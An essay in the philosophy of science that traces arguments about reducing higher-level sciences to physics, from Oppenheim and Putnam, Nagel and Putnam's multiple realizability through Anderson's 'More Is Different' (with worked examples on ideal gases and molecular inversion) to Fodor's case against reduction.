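# Multiple realizability and the reduction of higher-level sciences to physics, from Anderson's "More Is Different" onward

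## Reduction and multiple realizability before 1972

Reductionism about the sciences is the view that what philosophers call the special sciences (chemistry, biology, psychology, economics and all the others besides fundamental physics) ultimately reduce to fundamental physics. Most parties to the dispute agree that brains and economies contain only physical matter, but they disagree about whether the laws and classifications of psychology and economics could be derived from those of physics, even given unlimited time.

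Two arguments against reducing higher-level sciences to physics have dominated the discussion. In the 1960s philosophers of mind noticed that the same psychological state might have different physical make-ups in different creatures, a possibility now known as multiple realizability. In 1972 the physicist Philip Anderson argued that knowing the laws of the parts does not let anyone work out the behaviour of the whole. The philosophers were arguing against a picture of the sciences that had become precise only a few years earlier.

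### Six levels, from particles to societies

In 1958 Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam, in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis*, sorted what scientists study into six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. Everything above the bottom level had to consist entirely of things from the level below, and nothing could have a part from a higher level. The steps between levels also had to be natural in light of current science.

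Their definition of reduction came from earlier work by Oppenheim and John Kemeny. Suppose one theory has terms that another lacks, as psychology has "hunger" and physics does not. The first reduces to the second if the second explains every observation the first explains, with at least as good a ratio of simplicity to explanatory power. The reduction is a micro-reduction if the first theory also deals with wholes whose parts all belong to the subject matter of the second. Zoology would micro-reduce to cell biology once cell biologists could explain, from facts about cells, every observation zoologists can explain now.

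Micro-reductions are too easy to produce without some limit on vocabulary. If an atom is called "Tran" whenever it belongs to a transparent substance, then water is transparent because all its atoms are Tran. This has the form of a micro-reduction but explains nothing. Oppenheim and Putnam therefore limited each level to the theoretical terms scientists normally used for things on that level. For particles, these included position in space and time, mass-energy and electric charge.

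Oppenheim and Putnam called the idea of explaining human conduct directly from atomic physics fantastic. They proposed reducing one level at a time instead. Micro-reduction is transitive, so if psychology reduces to the behaviour of neurons, the behaviour of neurons to biochemistry, and biochemistry to atomic physics, then psychology reduces to atomic physics. They added that deriving a single person's behaviour from elementary particles would still be "hopelessly impractical".

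Oppenheim and Putnam's evidence was a survey of past successes. Economists had explained Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, by the preferences and choices of individuals. Watson and Crick's model of DNA showed how a cell's genetic material could copy itself, and quantum theory accounted for valence and the periodic table. Oppenheim and Putnam admitted that reduction had not got far with social groups, and they asked only for tentative acceptance of the hypothesis. The survey has a further weakness, which is that most of the successes it lists were partial. Partial reductions need not chain together as complete ones do, because the part of cell biology that chemists have explained may not be the part that a psychologist needs.

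### Nagel's model and the ideal gas

Three years later, in *The Structure of Science*, Ernest Nagel required the laws of the reduced theory to follow logically from the reducing theory. The weaker standard, that the reducing theory cover the same observations, also admits cases that look like replacement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* gives the example of the phlogiston theory of combustion, which chemists abandoned in favour of oxygen.

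Trivial cases aside, the conclusion of a valid deduction cannot contain a term that is missing from its premises. "Temperature" appears in the gas law but not in the postulates of mechanics, so the law cannot be deduced from those postulates alone. Nagel therefore set two formal conditions for reduction. *Connectability* requires additional assumptions that link each missing term to terms of the reducing theory. *Derivability* requires that the laws of the reduced theory follow from the reducing theory and these assumptions. Later writers called the linking assumptions bridge laws, which was not Nagel's phrase, and the whole scheme Nagelian reduction.

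The ideal gas was Nagel's main example. The algebra below follows *Pressure, Temperature, and RMS Speed*, a textbook chapter from the University of Central Florida.

A box of length L has an end wall of area A, so its volume V is LA. It holds N particles, each of mass m, that bounce off the walls without losing energy.

1. A particle that hits the end wall with velocity component vₓ bounces straight back in that direction, so its momentum changes by 2mvₓ.
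2. It crosses the box and returns to the same wall after a time 2L/vₓ. The average force it exerts is the momentum change divided by that time, which is mvₓ²/L.
3. All N particles together exert a force Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/L, where the angle brackets mark an average over the particles.
4. If the motion has no preferred direction, the three components contribute equally, and ⟨vₓ²⟩ = ⟨v²⟩/3.
5. Pressure is force divided by area, so p = Nm⟨v²⟩/(3V). Writing K for the mean kinetic energy ½m⟨v²⟩, this becomes pV = ⅔NK.

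So far there is no mention of temperature. Now add the bridge law K = (3/2)kT, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which NIST, the American standards institute, gives as 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, a warm room, each particle has on average about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Substituting for K gives

pV = NkT,

which is the ideal gas law.

Besides Newton's laws, the derivation needed a hypothesis about what gases consist of, a statistical assumption about how the particles move (step 4), and the bridge law. As Nagel remarked, people call this a reduction of thermodynamics to mechanics because Newton's laws are the most general of the premises.

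Nagel considered whether the bridge law spells out what "temperature" means, is a convention, or is a factual hypothesis. He ruled out the first option because someone who says that the milk is at 10 °C is not talking about molecules and may never have heard of them. He thought the choice between the other two depends on how one sets out the theory.

The textbook derivation shows why this matters, because it reverses the last step. It assumes pV = NkT and derives the relation between energy and temperature from it. If physicists had no other support for that relation, using it to derive the gas law would be circular. Nagel wrote that a kinetic theory with only this one result would be "dead wood from which only artificially suspended fruit could be gathered". But the theory has other support. If molecules are assumed to have some size and attract each other slightly, the theory yields the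 van der Waals law, which fits real gases better. Separate calculations of Avogadro's number from heat measurements, the jitter of small particles in a fluid and the structure of crystals also give nearly the same value.

The form of a bridge law also matters. Suppose psychologists have a law that whenever A occurs, C follows, and physicists have a law that whenever B occurs, D follows. To derive the first law from the second, one must be able to infer B from A and then C from D. A link stating only that B is sufficient for A does not license the inference from A to B. Nagel made a related point in a footnote. If every link has the form "A if and only if B", one can substitute B for A throughout and translate each law from one science to the other, but the derivation may fail if some links run only one way.

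Critics soon objected that even the standard examples of reduction are not strict deductions. Under Galileo's law, a body falling near the ground has constant acceleration, while in Newton's theory the acceleration changes slightly with height. The two are therefore inconsistent, and Newton's theory entails at most an approximation to Galileo's law. Nagel accepted this in 1970 and counted approximations among the auxiliary assumptions. That seems the right response, and his account still requires bridge laws.

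### Pain in mammals and octopuses

The next argument relies on the distinction between types and tokens, which the philosopher C. S. Peirce introduced by counting words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Types and Tokens* illustrates it with Gertrude Stein's line "Rose is a rose is a rose is a rose", which contains three sorts of word (types) and ten individual inscriptions (tokens). Likewise, when two people hold the same belief, there is one type of belief and two tokens of it.

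Physicalism about the mind has a weaker and a stronger form. Token physicalism, the weaker form, is the view that every particular event, including every pain, is a physical event. The mind-brain identity theory, which had prominent defenders in the 1950s and 1960s, also identifies the type *pain* with a type of brain state, as physicists identify the temperature of a gas with mean molecular kinetic energy. One can hold token physicalism without the identity theory, because every pain could be a physical event even if there were nothing physical that all pains had in common.

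Nine years after his paper with Oppenheim, Hilary Putnam attacked the identity theory in *Psychological Predicates* (1967), now known from its reprint in Putnam (1975) as *The nature of mental states*. He argued that the identity theorist has to find one physical-chemical state that an organism's brain is in whenever the organism feels pain, and at no other time. Mammals, reptiles and molluscs must all be capable of being in this state (octopuses are molluscs, and Putnam had no doubt that they feel pain). No physically possible creature that cannot feel pain may be capable of it. As a matter of natural law, the state must also occur in any extraterrestrial that feels pain.

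Putnam allowed that evolution might everywhere arrive at the same physical basis for pain, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and ended up with nearly the same structure. He still thought the hypothesis ambitious. It is even more ambitious when extended to every psychological state, as the identity theory requires. If mammals and octopuses share even one state, such as hunger, that has a different physical correlate in each, the theory is false.

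The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* puts the argument into premises and a conclusion, roughly as follows:

1. At least some mental kinds are multiply realizable by distinct physical kinds.
2. If a mental kind is multiply realizable by distinct physical kinds, it is not identical to any one of them.
3. Therefore at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

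The argument is valid, and the second premise follows from what identity is. A mass of one kilogram and a mass of 2.2 pounds are the same property (rounding aside), so nothing could have one without the other. Likewise, if pain were the firing of a certain sort of nerve fibre, nothing could be in pain without that firing. One possible exception is enough to refute the identity, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* stresses, and the exception need not occur in nature.

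The remaining premise, the first, can mean either of two claims. *Multiple realization* is the claim that different physical kinds actually underlie the same mental kind in existing creatures. *Multiple realizability* is the claim that they could. The octopus is a candidate for the first, while a robot or a Martian that feels pain is a candidate only for the second. The weaker claim is enough to refute an identity between mental and physical kinds, and many philosophers have found it obvious. But if every animal on Earth had the same physical basis for hunger, scientists could still match the psychology of existing animals with their neurophysiology, even if a Martian's hunger could have a different basis. Showing that this matching must fail requires actual cases. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that some state such as hunger would have different correlates in mammal and octopus,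 but he cited no measurements.

Putnam also anticipated that an identity theorist could try to escape the objection by joining the mammal's state and the octopus's state with an "or" and calling the result a single physical state. He replied that this "does not have to be taken seriously," but the later literature shows that he dismissed it too quickly.

Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state. A functional description specifies a system's states only by the probabilities with which sensory inputs and current states lead to other states and to behaviour. It leaves open what the system is made of, as a computer program leaves open the hardware it runs on. The vocabulary of realization grew out of this comparison. A realizer is the lower-level property or mechanism in virtue of which something has a higher-level property on a given occasion. For example, transistors may realize a calculation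 in one machine and gears in another.

None of this was yet an attack on reduction in general. Putnam supposed that the laws of psychology would follow from functional descriptions of organisms together with identities such as "being in pain is such-and-such a functional state", and he compared the reasoning to other scientific reductions. The claim that pain is not a brain state does not imply that psychology is irreducible to physics without a further premise about what reduction requires. Jerry Fodor supplied one in 1974 and extended the argument to all the special sciences.

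### What "reducible in principle" can mean

By the late 1960s a philosopher who called psychology reducible in principle could have meant any of four things.

- *Determination*, which philosophers also call supervenience: there is no higher-level difference without a physical difference. Two towns alike in every physical respect, surroundings and history included, have the same unemployment rate.
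- *Deducibility*: an ideal reasoner who had all the physical laws and all the physical facts could derive every higher-level fact.
- *Kind matching*: every higher-level kind, meaning a classification that figures in the laws of some science, corresponds as a matter of law to a physical kind.
- *Explanatory sufficiency*: physics can explain whatever the higher-level science explains.

Determination is the weakest of the first three. Deducibility entails it, because if the higher-level facts follow validly from the physics, two situations with the same physics must have the same higher-level facts. Determination may not entail deducibility, because the physical facts might settle a question even if the answer has no finite derivation.

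Whether an ideal reasoner could derive the higher-level facts from physics depends largely on what the reasoner knows at the start. The mathematician Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces and the position and momentum of every particle, and could predict the future in every detail. Nagel held that Laplace was demonstrably wrong, since such an intelligence could not validly draw a conclusion about temperature from premises that never mention it. Letting the reasoner know what the higher-level words mean would fix this. But the reasoner should not also be given bridge laws, because someone who thinks that pain accompanies certain brain states through a brute extra law outside physics should not count as believing that physics yields the facts about pain.

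Kind matching also entails determination, at least among situations that obey the same laws, because a lawful "if and only if" settles the higher-level kind once the physical kind is present. Determination does not entail kind matching, as multiple realizability shows. The state of an octopus's body may settle whether the octopus is hungry, and the state of a mouse's body whether the mouse is, even if no one physical kind corresponds to hunger in both. Deducibility does not entail kind matching either, since an ideal reasoner could work out each case separately, and kind matching does not entail deducibility, since the matching laws might be brute. If Putnam's first premise is true, it therefore counts against kind matching but not against determination or deducibility.

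How explanatory sufficiency relates to the other three depends on what an explanation is. Many philosophers of the period held that to explain a law is to deduce it from other laws, and on that view deducing a law from physics also explains it. An example in Ned Block's *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (1996) gives some reason to doubt this. Someone puts coins into a machine and a box of candy comes out. A full description of the particles in the machine and the coins, together with the laws of physics, implies that the candy comes out. But this deduction covers only one machine. It leaves out what that machine has in common with candy machines that work differently inside, which may be what someone asking for an explanation wants to know. Explanatory sufficiency on its own also guarantees none of the other three. A special science leaves many facts unexplained, and physicists could match all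 its explanations without being able to derive those facts.

On this reading, the 1958 hypothesis was mostly the claim that a lower-level science can explain the observations that a higher-level one explains. Oppenheim and Putnam wrote that one could use the lower science in place of the higher even where the higher one's theoretical terms could not be defined in the lower one's. Multiple realizability therefore damages their official position less than is often supposed. It is a greater problem for Nagel's model, because substituting terms throughout a law requires a two-way link between the terms of the two sciences. That link fails if, for example, hunger has a different physical basis in octopuses than in other animals.

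The words "in principle" set aside limits of time, data and computing power. Nobody can track each particle in a litre of gas, and Nagel thought in 1961 that huge mathematical difficulties were almost all that kept the rest of chemistry from being reduced to quantum theory. These are obstacles to reduction in practice. Usefulness is also a practical matter. Nagel observed that even if biology did reduce to quantum mechanics, a biologist studying inheritance might still do better with the theory of genes. A faster computer would help with the gas and perhaps with the chemistry, but if there is no physical kind common to every hungry animal, it would not produce one.

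## Anderson's argument in "More Is Different", 1967 to 1972

Philip Anderson came to the question of reduction through a dispute about which physicists do fundamental work. He studied solids at Bell Telephone Laboratories and taught for part of each year at Cambridge. *More Is Different* (Anderson 1972) expands a lecture he gave in 1967 at the University of California's La Jolla campus.

Anderson was answering the physicist Victor Weisskopf, who had divided research into two kinds. Intensive research looks for fundamental laws, while extensive research explains phenomena by known laws. Weisskopf counted high-energy physics and much of nuclear physics as intensive, and solid-state physics, plasma physics and perhaps biology as extensive. Anderson had heard a leading materials scientist quote the passage at a meeting on fundamental problems in condensed matter physics, to persuade the participants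 that their field had few or no such problems. Funding was also at stake. Zangwill (2022), in *Philip Anderson*, recounts that high-energy physicists had for decades cited the fundamental character of their work when they asked governments to pay for accelerators, and that the dispute later reached Congress.

### Reduction without construction

"We must all start with reductionism, which I fully accept," Anderson wrote. He assumed that minds, bodies and all the matter anyone knows in detail obey one set of fundamental laws, which for ordinary matter are the laws of electrodynamics and quantum theory. But his reductionism requires only that the same basic laws hold everywhere, which is less than the derivation Nagel asked for.

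What he rejected was the constructionist hypothesis, the claim that one could start from the fundamental laws and reconstruct the universe. He thought it failed because of scale and complexity. The behaviour of a very large number of particles is not a simple extrapolation from the behaviour of a few, and new properties appear at each level. He arranged the sciences in a table in which the things studied by science X obey the laws of science Y:

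| Science X | Science Y |
|---|---|
| Social sciences | Psychology |
| Psychology | Physiology |
| … | … |
| Cell biology | Molecular biology |
| Molecular biology | Chemistry |
| Chemistry | Many-body physics |
| Physics of solids and other many-body systems | Particle physics |

The table looks much like the six levels of Oppenheim and Putnam, who wanted to reduce them one at a time. Anderson denied that X is "just applied Y" even when X is only one level above Y. He thought that each level needs new laws and concepts, and that finding them takes as much creativity as it did at the level before.

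An electron in a metal obeys the same equations as an electron in an atom. Anderson's claim does not depend on different basic laws taking over at different sizes, as when astronomers need general relativity for the cosmos. To show how something new could appear under the same laws, Anderson used broken symmetry. A system has a symmetry if it looks the same from different viewpoints, as a plain sphere does from every side. A symmetry is broken when the system's state has less symmetry than the laws that govern it.

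### Why ammonia has no dipole moment

Chemists draw the ammonia molecule as a pyramid, with one nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogens at the base. The nitrogen carries some negative charge and the hydrogens some positive charge, so the pyramid ought to have an electric dipole moment, a separation of charge along its axis. This puzzled Anderson as a graduate student, because his professor had just proved that no nucleus has a dipole moment. The proof relied only on the symmetry of space and time, so it should have applied to molecules too.

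The proof turned out to apply only to stationary states, which do not change in time, and the pyramid is not one of them. The nitrogen can pass through the triangle of hydrogens to the other side, even though the molecule lacks the energy to get over the barrier between the two positions. This quantum tunnelling turns the molecule inside out about 3 × 10¹⁰ times per second.

A two-state model shows how the dipole disappears. Let L be the pyramid pointing one way, with dipole +d, and R the pyramid pointing the other way, with dipole −d.

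1. L and R have the same energy, and tunnelling connects them. The states of definite energy are therefore the combinations (L + R)/√2 and (L − R)/√2. Their energies differ by a small amount Δ, the tunnelling splitting.
2. In both combinations L and R each have probability ½, so the average dipole is ½d − ½d = 0.
3. A molecule that starts as L is a mixture of the two combinations. The probability of finding it as R after a time t is sin²(πΔt/h), where h is Planck's constant. It is back at L after a time h/Δ, so it inverts with frequency Δ/h.

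Spectroscopists can therefore find the inversion rate by measuring Δ, which they usually give in inverse centimetres. One inverse centimetre corresponds to 3 × 10¹⁰ inversions per second, Anderson's round figure for ammonia. Theorists predicted the splitting in 1932, and experimenters detected it with microwaves two years later.

Anderson stated without proof the general rule that a stationary state must have the same symmetry as the laws. He warned that he was oversimplifying, and the rule does need an exception for distinct states that share exactly the same energy. With that exception it holds for every isolated system, so the apparent violations by tables and sugar crystals need an explanation.

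### How tunnelling dies away

The explanation is that tunnelling slows down exponentially. Plotted against the position of the central atom, the energy of the molecule has two equal valleys with a hill between them. The atom vibrates in its valley f₀ times per second. Inside the hill its quantum wave shrinks exponentially with distance, so the inversion frequency is roughly

f ≈ f₀e^(−S), where S is proportional to w√(mV).

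Here w is the distance between the valleys, m is the moving mass and V is the height of the hill. In ammonia, f₀ is about 3 × 10¹³ per second. The molecule inverts at about a thousandth of that rate, so S is about 6.9. Doubling the moving mass would raise S to about 9.8 and slow the inversion about 17-fold, while doubling S would slow it a thousandfold.

Anderson's next case was phosphine, PH₃, in which phosphorus replaces nitrogen. He wrote that it is twice as heavy as ammonia and inverts at one-tenth the frequency, which would be 3 × 10⁹ times per second. But no experiment had detected this inversion. Sousa-Silva, Tennyson and Yurchenko (2016), in *Tunnelling splitting in the phosphine molecule*, cite unsuccessful searches from 1933 onward, including one published in 1971. They calculated that the splitting in the molecule's lowest state is at most about 10⁻¹⁰ inverse centimetres, which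 corresponds to about three inversions per second. If they are right, Anderson's figure was too high by a factor of about a billion.

A guess based on weight goes wrong because the mass in the double-well formula is only about a tenth larger for phosphine than for ammonia, since the light hydrogens do most of the moving. But phosphine's barrier is about 11,000 inverse centimetres high, against about 2,000 in ammonia, and its pyramid is about twice as tall. Together these differences multiply S by about five. Three inversions per second would require an S of about 30, a little over four times ammonia's value of 6.9, so the crude formula does quite well. A tenfold slowdown would require S to rise only to 9.2.

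The calculation by Sousa-Silva and colleagues also shows the exponential dependence within a single molecule. When phosphine is already vibrating in the direction of the inversion, its energy is closer to the top of the barrier. The splitting rises to 10⁻⁵ inverse centimetres with three quanta of vibration and to 0.0165 with seven. The total increase is at least a hundred-million-fold, with no change in mass.

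Spectroscopists have since looked for the splitting in these excited states. Okuda (2018), in *Search for inversion splitting of phosphine*, measured the three-quantum band with spectral lines 150 kilohertz wide. The predicted splitting was 300 kilohertz, but none appeared. Anderson's rate implies a splitting of at least 3 gigahertz, about 20,000 times the width of the lines. Mishra, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of confinement on PH3 and OH3+ inversion*, say that the barrier effectively quenches tunnelling. Das, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry classification of hyperfine rovibrational molecular phase space*, still modelled phosphine as vibrating about a single shape, without inversion.

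Anderson also seems to have been wrong about phosphorus trifluoride, PF₃. He knew nobody had seen it invert, but he was sure it would "in a reasonable time". Fluorine is much heavier than hydrogen, so the moving mass is about seven times that of phosphine. Even if its barrier were the same as phosphine's, S would be about 80, and an inversion would take over 10²¹ seconds, thousands of times the age of the universe. If S were 15 per cent smaller, an inversion would still take hundreds of millions of years.

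None of this weakens the argument, which depends only on inversion becoming negligible as molecules get larger and heavier, and this happens sooner than Anderson thought.

Anderson thought it no longer made sense to expect inversion in a molecule as large as sugar, which has about 40 atoms. Living organisms make sugar molecules that all twist the same way, and neither tunnelling nor ordinary heat turns one into its mirror image. Chemists who synthesize sugar near thermal equilibrium get both forms in equal numbers on average, so the population has the mirror symmetry that each molecule lacks.

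Some crystals have a dipole moment in every repeating cell. Reversing every dipole leaves the energy exactly the same, but without an outside field the reversal would take far longer than the age of the universe. The tunnelling rate of a finite crystal is never exactly zero, and its exact stationary states are still symmetric, though nobody will ever find the crystal in one. The symmetry breaks exactly only in the thermodynamic limit, where the number of particles goes to infinity. Philosophers have argued since 2002 about whether that limit blocks derivation.

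### Shape, rigidity and superconductivity

Anderson challenged his readers to predict the inversion of ammonia from quantum mechanics without using the molecule's pyramid shape at any stage, even though no stationary state has that shape. (The philosopher Robin Hendry later used molecular shape to argue that molecules have powers which the laws of their parts do not fix.) Nuclear physicists had faced a similar problem. Until about 1950 they thought of the nucleus as a featureless little ball. Then they realized that it can be shaped like a football or a plate, which affects its reactions and spectrum. The idea required no new fundamental law and came from everyday intuition about how solid bodies turn and vibrate.

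Three or ten particles whirling around each other do not have a definite shape. The shape is rigorously defined only in the limit of infinitely many particles. Physicists recognize a football-shaped nucleus because its spectrum is an imperfect version of the one a large football-shaped body would have. Someone with only the fundamental laws and a computer, Anderson wrote, would have to do "two impossible things" to reach this result: solve a problem with infinitely many bodies, and then apply the solution to a finite one.

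In very large systems, broken symmetry is normal. The laws of physics are the same at every point in space, but a crystal has atoms at some points and not at others. The atoms have lower energy when they keep fixed positions relative to each other, so a push on one end moves the whole crystal. Anderson called this rigidity. He suggested that an intelligent being made of gas might find an ordinary crystal more puzzling than superfluid helium.

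A superconductor is rigid in a less obvious way. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes cooled mercury to 4.2 kelvin and found that its electrical resistance vanished. This was not explained until 1957, when John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer proposed that electrons of opposite spin and momentum form pairs (Chandra, Coleman and Yu, 2025, *Philip Warren Anderson*). The wave that describes the pairs has a phase, an angle giving its position in its cycle. The laws are the same for every angle, but in a superconductor all the pairs share one phase across the whole sample, much as the atoms of a crystal keep to one lattice.

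Anderson says physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they explained it. This delay is good evidence that the explanation was not a routine application of known laws. It does little to show that the laws cannot yield an explanation, since physicists eventually found one that starts from electrons and their interactions.

Morrison (2006), in *Emergence, Reduction, and Theoretical Principles*, points out that the 1957 theory of superconductivity is an approximate model, which should not give exact results, yet superconductors carry currents for years without measurable loss. She attributes the exactness to the broken symmetry, and holds that physicists need the detailed model only for such things as the mechanism and the temperature at which superconductivity sets in. If she is right, a physicist could replace the account of the electrons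 and still predict infinite conductivity. That supports Anderson's view that broken symmetry has explanatory value of its own, though a reductionist can still ask why the electrons break the symmetry.

### From crystals to living things

Anderson presented the rest of the paper as speculation. He suggested that the next kind of order after crystals might be order that carries information. DNA is regular enough for a cell to read along it, but its contents vary from one position to the next, like a line of type. Living things also show regularity in time. They need cyclic processes to draw energy steadily from the environment, and regular pulses can carry information, as they do in speech. Anderson placed specialization of function at a higher level. He wrote that at some point we should stop talking about decreasing symmetry and speak of increasing complication.

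He gave no derivations or measurements for these steps, and he admitted that many-body physics might have no useful parallel with the complexity of biology or culture. The evidence from ammonia and superconductors therefore does little by itself to support claims about economics. He was willing to make the general claim that analysis often works but synthesis hardly ever does. Biologists had reduced genetics to biochemistry with great success, but he did not expect anyone to build up an organism from chemistry. He complained about molecular biologists who wanted to turn everything from the common cold to the religious instinct into "only" chemistry.

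Anderson still wanted the sciences to stay connected. The physicist Brian Pippard had advised scientists to cultivate their own valleys instead of building roads over the mountains between them. Anderson disagreed, arguing that such roads are often the quickest way to another part of one's own science. He closed with an exchange in which F. Scott Fitzgerald observes that the rich are different from us, and Ernest Hemingway replies that they have more money.

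### Which kind of reducibility fails

Anderson clearly accepted determination. If the same laws control all matter, minds included, two situations that are alike in every physical respect should not differ psychologically or economically. He did not discuss kind matching. It is less clear whether he denied that an ideal reasoner could deduce the higher-level sciences from physics.

Some of Anderson's passages sound like denials that higher-level behavior can be derived from the fundamental laws. He wrote that a crystal shows its new symmetry "unpredictably", and that phase transitions violate even the microscopic equations of motion "in a sense". But in the same discussion he added that the system does not really violate the symmetry of space and time. He also tended to speak of difficulty, writing that the shape of the nucleus would have been "extremely difficult to derive synthetically"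 from the laws and that synthesis in general is "all but impossible". This wording suggests he thought such derivations exist but are very hard to carry out.

The remark about two impossible things comes closest to a denial in principle. But a nucleus contains a few hundred particles at most, and quantum mechanics gives it definite energy levels whether or not anyone can calculate them. An ideal reasoner could solve this finite problem directly, without the infinite one. The infinite limit is needed only to define exactly what it means for the nucleus to have a shape. A reasoner who never thought of shape would still calculate all the energies correctly, but wouldn't understand why they follow the pattern of a rotating football.

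The paper therefore supports two claims. The first is that scientists cannot in practice get from the fundamental laws to higher-level behaviour without ideas they pick up by studying that behaviour. This is a limit on human ability, and claims about what can be done "in principle" ignore such limits. The second, a denial of explanatory sufficiency, is that the laws of the parts do not explain the whole by themselves, because the explanation needs concepts such as shape and rigidity. This claim is less secure, since a reductionist can answer that shape and rigidity are definable in terms of the positions of atoms, so physics supplies the explanation once somebody has thought of the definitions. Anderson himself wrote that the role of broken symmetry in inert matter was now understood, "at least in principle".

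Morrison also takes Anderson's target to be a claim about explanation. Others have read more into the paper. In their memoir, Chandra and colleagues say he argued that emergent phenomena cannot be deduced from the fundamental parts. In *On emergence from the perspective of symmetry-breaking in physical science*, Moon and LaRock (2017) use the name "Anderson's Thesis" for the claim that laws at the micro level cannot explain symmetry breaking. They argue that the explanation needs an additional law, that systems settle into their lowest-energy state. But Anderson treated this as ordinary physics when he explained the dipole moments of crystals. They also misquote him. He wrote "in this case we can see how the whole becomes" very different from the sum of its parts, and they print "We can now see that the whole becomes". Anderson meant that physicists understand how the difference arises in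 one kind of case, which hardly suggests that it is inexplicable.

### From manifesto to "emergence"

The 1972 paper uses neither the word "emergence" nor the term "multiple realizability." Anderson never asked whether physically different systems could realize the same higher-level property, and he cited none of the philosophers who had.

Anderson adopted the language of emergence later. In *Is Complexity Physics?*, Anderson (1991) called the article an early manifesto for an "infinitely quiet revolution" in which physicists had begun to derive complexity from simplicity. He now described a new symmetry as an "emergent property", a term he traced to nineteenth-century debates about evolution. *Questions and answers with Philip W. Anderson* (Matthews 2012) quotes him calling the article "an early attack on the naive reductionist philosophy", by which he meant the view that the most important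 task of science is to find the underlying laws. One can reject this view about priorities and still hold that the laws entail everything else. Anderson also said he had thought of the article as a "purely personal letting off of steam" until some 30 years later, when an eminent scientist told him that he had changed their life.

Many scientists read "More Is Different" as an attack on reductionism. A 1994 profile, which Scientific American later reposted as *Philip Anderson, Gruff Guru of Physics and Complexity Research, Dies*, called it a rallying cry for anti-reductionists. According to Zangwill, physiologists and ecologists who felt pushed aside by molecular biologists also welcomed it. About a decade after it appeared, Anderson helped to found the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems. In 1987 he, the economist Kenneth Arrow and the physicist David Pines brought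 physicists and economists together there. Bouchaud (2023), in *From Statistical Physics to Social Sciences*, writes that this meeting and its successors have so far had only limited influence on mainstream economics.

Some physicists now use "More Is Different" as a slogan for a weaker idea. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines an emergent property as one that a whole has and its parts lack, and leaves open whether such properties must be irreducible. Under this definition, the temperature of Nagel's gas would count as emergent because a single molecule has no temperature, even though the gas law is a standard example of successful reduction.

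Bouchaud also draws a point from the paper that it does not contain. The same large-scale behaviour can arise from very different microscopic parts, because only a few of their properties matter in the aggregate. This idea is very close to multiple realizability. He regards it as good news for economists, who may not need an exact account of how each person behaves.

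## Fodor and Putnam against reduction, 1974 to 1975

Multiple realizability counts against reduction only if reduction requires each higher-level kind to match a physical one. In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) argued that reduction as philosophers usually understood it does have this requirement, and that economics and psychology almost certainly cannot meet it. His subtitle, *The Disunity of Science as a Working Hypothesis*, was a reply to the title of Oppenheim and Putnam's paper.

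Fodor thought that philosophers had confused two claims. The first, which he accepted, is that physics is general: every event that falls under the laws of any science is a physical event, and so falls under the laws of physics. The second, which he thought probably false, is that the laws of every special science reduce to laws of physics. He believed that many physiological psychologists had made this mistake, and were committed to reducing psychology only because they thought its reducibility followed from the fact that mental events are physical.

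### The form of Fodor's argument

Fodor wrote a law of a special science as

(1) S₁x → S₂x,

which means roughly that S₁ situations bring about S₂ situations. To reduce it to physics, one needs three more laws:

(2a) S₁x ⇄ P₁x

(2b) S₂x ⇄ P₂x

(3) P₁x → P₂x

The last of these is a law of physics. The other two are bridge laws, and they hold in both directions. To derive (1), one goes from S₁ to P₁, then to P₂, and then to S₂. A science reduces to physics only if one can derive all its laws this way. Going through intermediate sciences makes no difference, because bridge laws chain together.

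Fodor read the double arrow in each bridge law as identifying events, so that every event of something's being S₁ is an event of its being P₁, and vice versa. The arrow cannot mean "causes", since causes and effects are not interchangeable. If it meant only that two properties always occur together, a dualist could accept the whole scheme, because mental events might accompany brain events by law without being physical. On Fodor's reading, reduction implies token physicalism and also the stronger claim that every S₁ event is the same kind of physical event.

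Fodor's test for a kind was whether it appears in a science's own laws. Many events consist of something moving to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no law applies to them for that reason, so they do not form a kind. He admitted that this test explains one murky notion, that of a kind, by another, that of a law, and that people who disagree about kinds will probably disagree about laws too.

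By this test P₁ and P₂ are physical kinds, because they figure in (3). A special science can therefore reduce only if each of its kinds has a physical kind that matches it exactly. Now suppose that S₁ has several unlike realizers, A₁ to Aₙ, and S₂ has realizers B₁ to Bₘ. The bridge statements become

S₁x ⇄ A₁x or A₂x or … or Aₙx

S₂x ⇄ B₁x or B₂x or … or Bₘx

Physicists may still have a law for each realizer, for example that A₁ leads to B₁ and A₂ leads to B₂, so whatever is A₁ or A₂ will be B₁ or B₂. A reductionist might replace (3) with this statement and continue the reduction.

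Fodor granted that the combined statement is true but denied that it is a law. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrate, and a law that friction causes heat, but he did not think it a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate or heat. If Fodor was right, the long disjunctions are not physical kinds, and the statements linking them to S₁ and S₂ are not laws either. Jaegwon Kim later argued that reductionists should take such disjunctions seriously.

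We can still deduce (1) if the lists of realizers are complete, because it follows from the disjunctive statements and the separate physical laws. Fodor recommended this looser arrangement as the right account of how the sciences are unified. He denied that higher-level kinds match physical kinds, but he did not deny determination or deducibility.

### Money and minds

Fodor's main example was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. He was willing to believe that every monetary exchange has a true physical description. But people have paid each other with wampum (strings of shell beads), dollar bills and signed cheques, so a description that covers every exchange "must be wildly disjunctive". If that description picked out a physical kind, it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale".

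Even a physical description that happened to match every actual case of money would not be a bridge law, because laws cover possible cases as well as actual ones. A bridge law for money would have to fit every system of payment that people could have adopted. Fodor imagined an immortal "econophysicist" who waits until history is over and then finds a physical description that fits every monetary exchange ever made. That description would list what happened to serve as money without covering what else could have.

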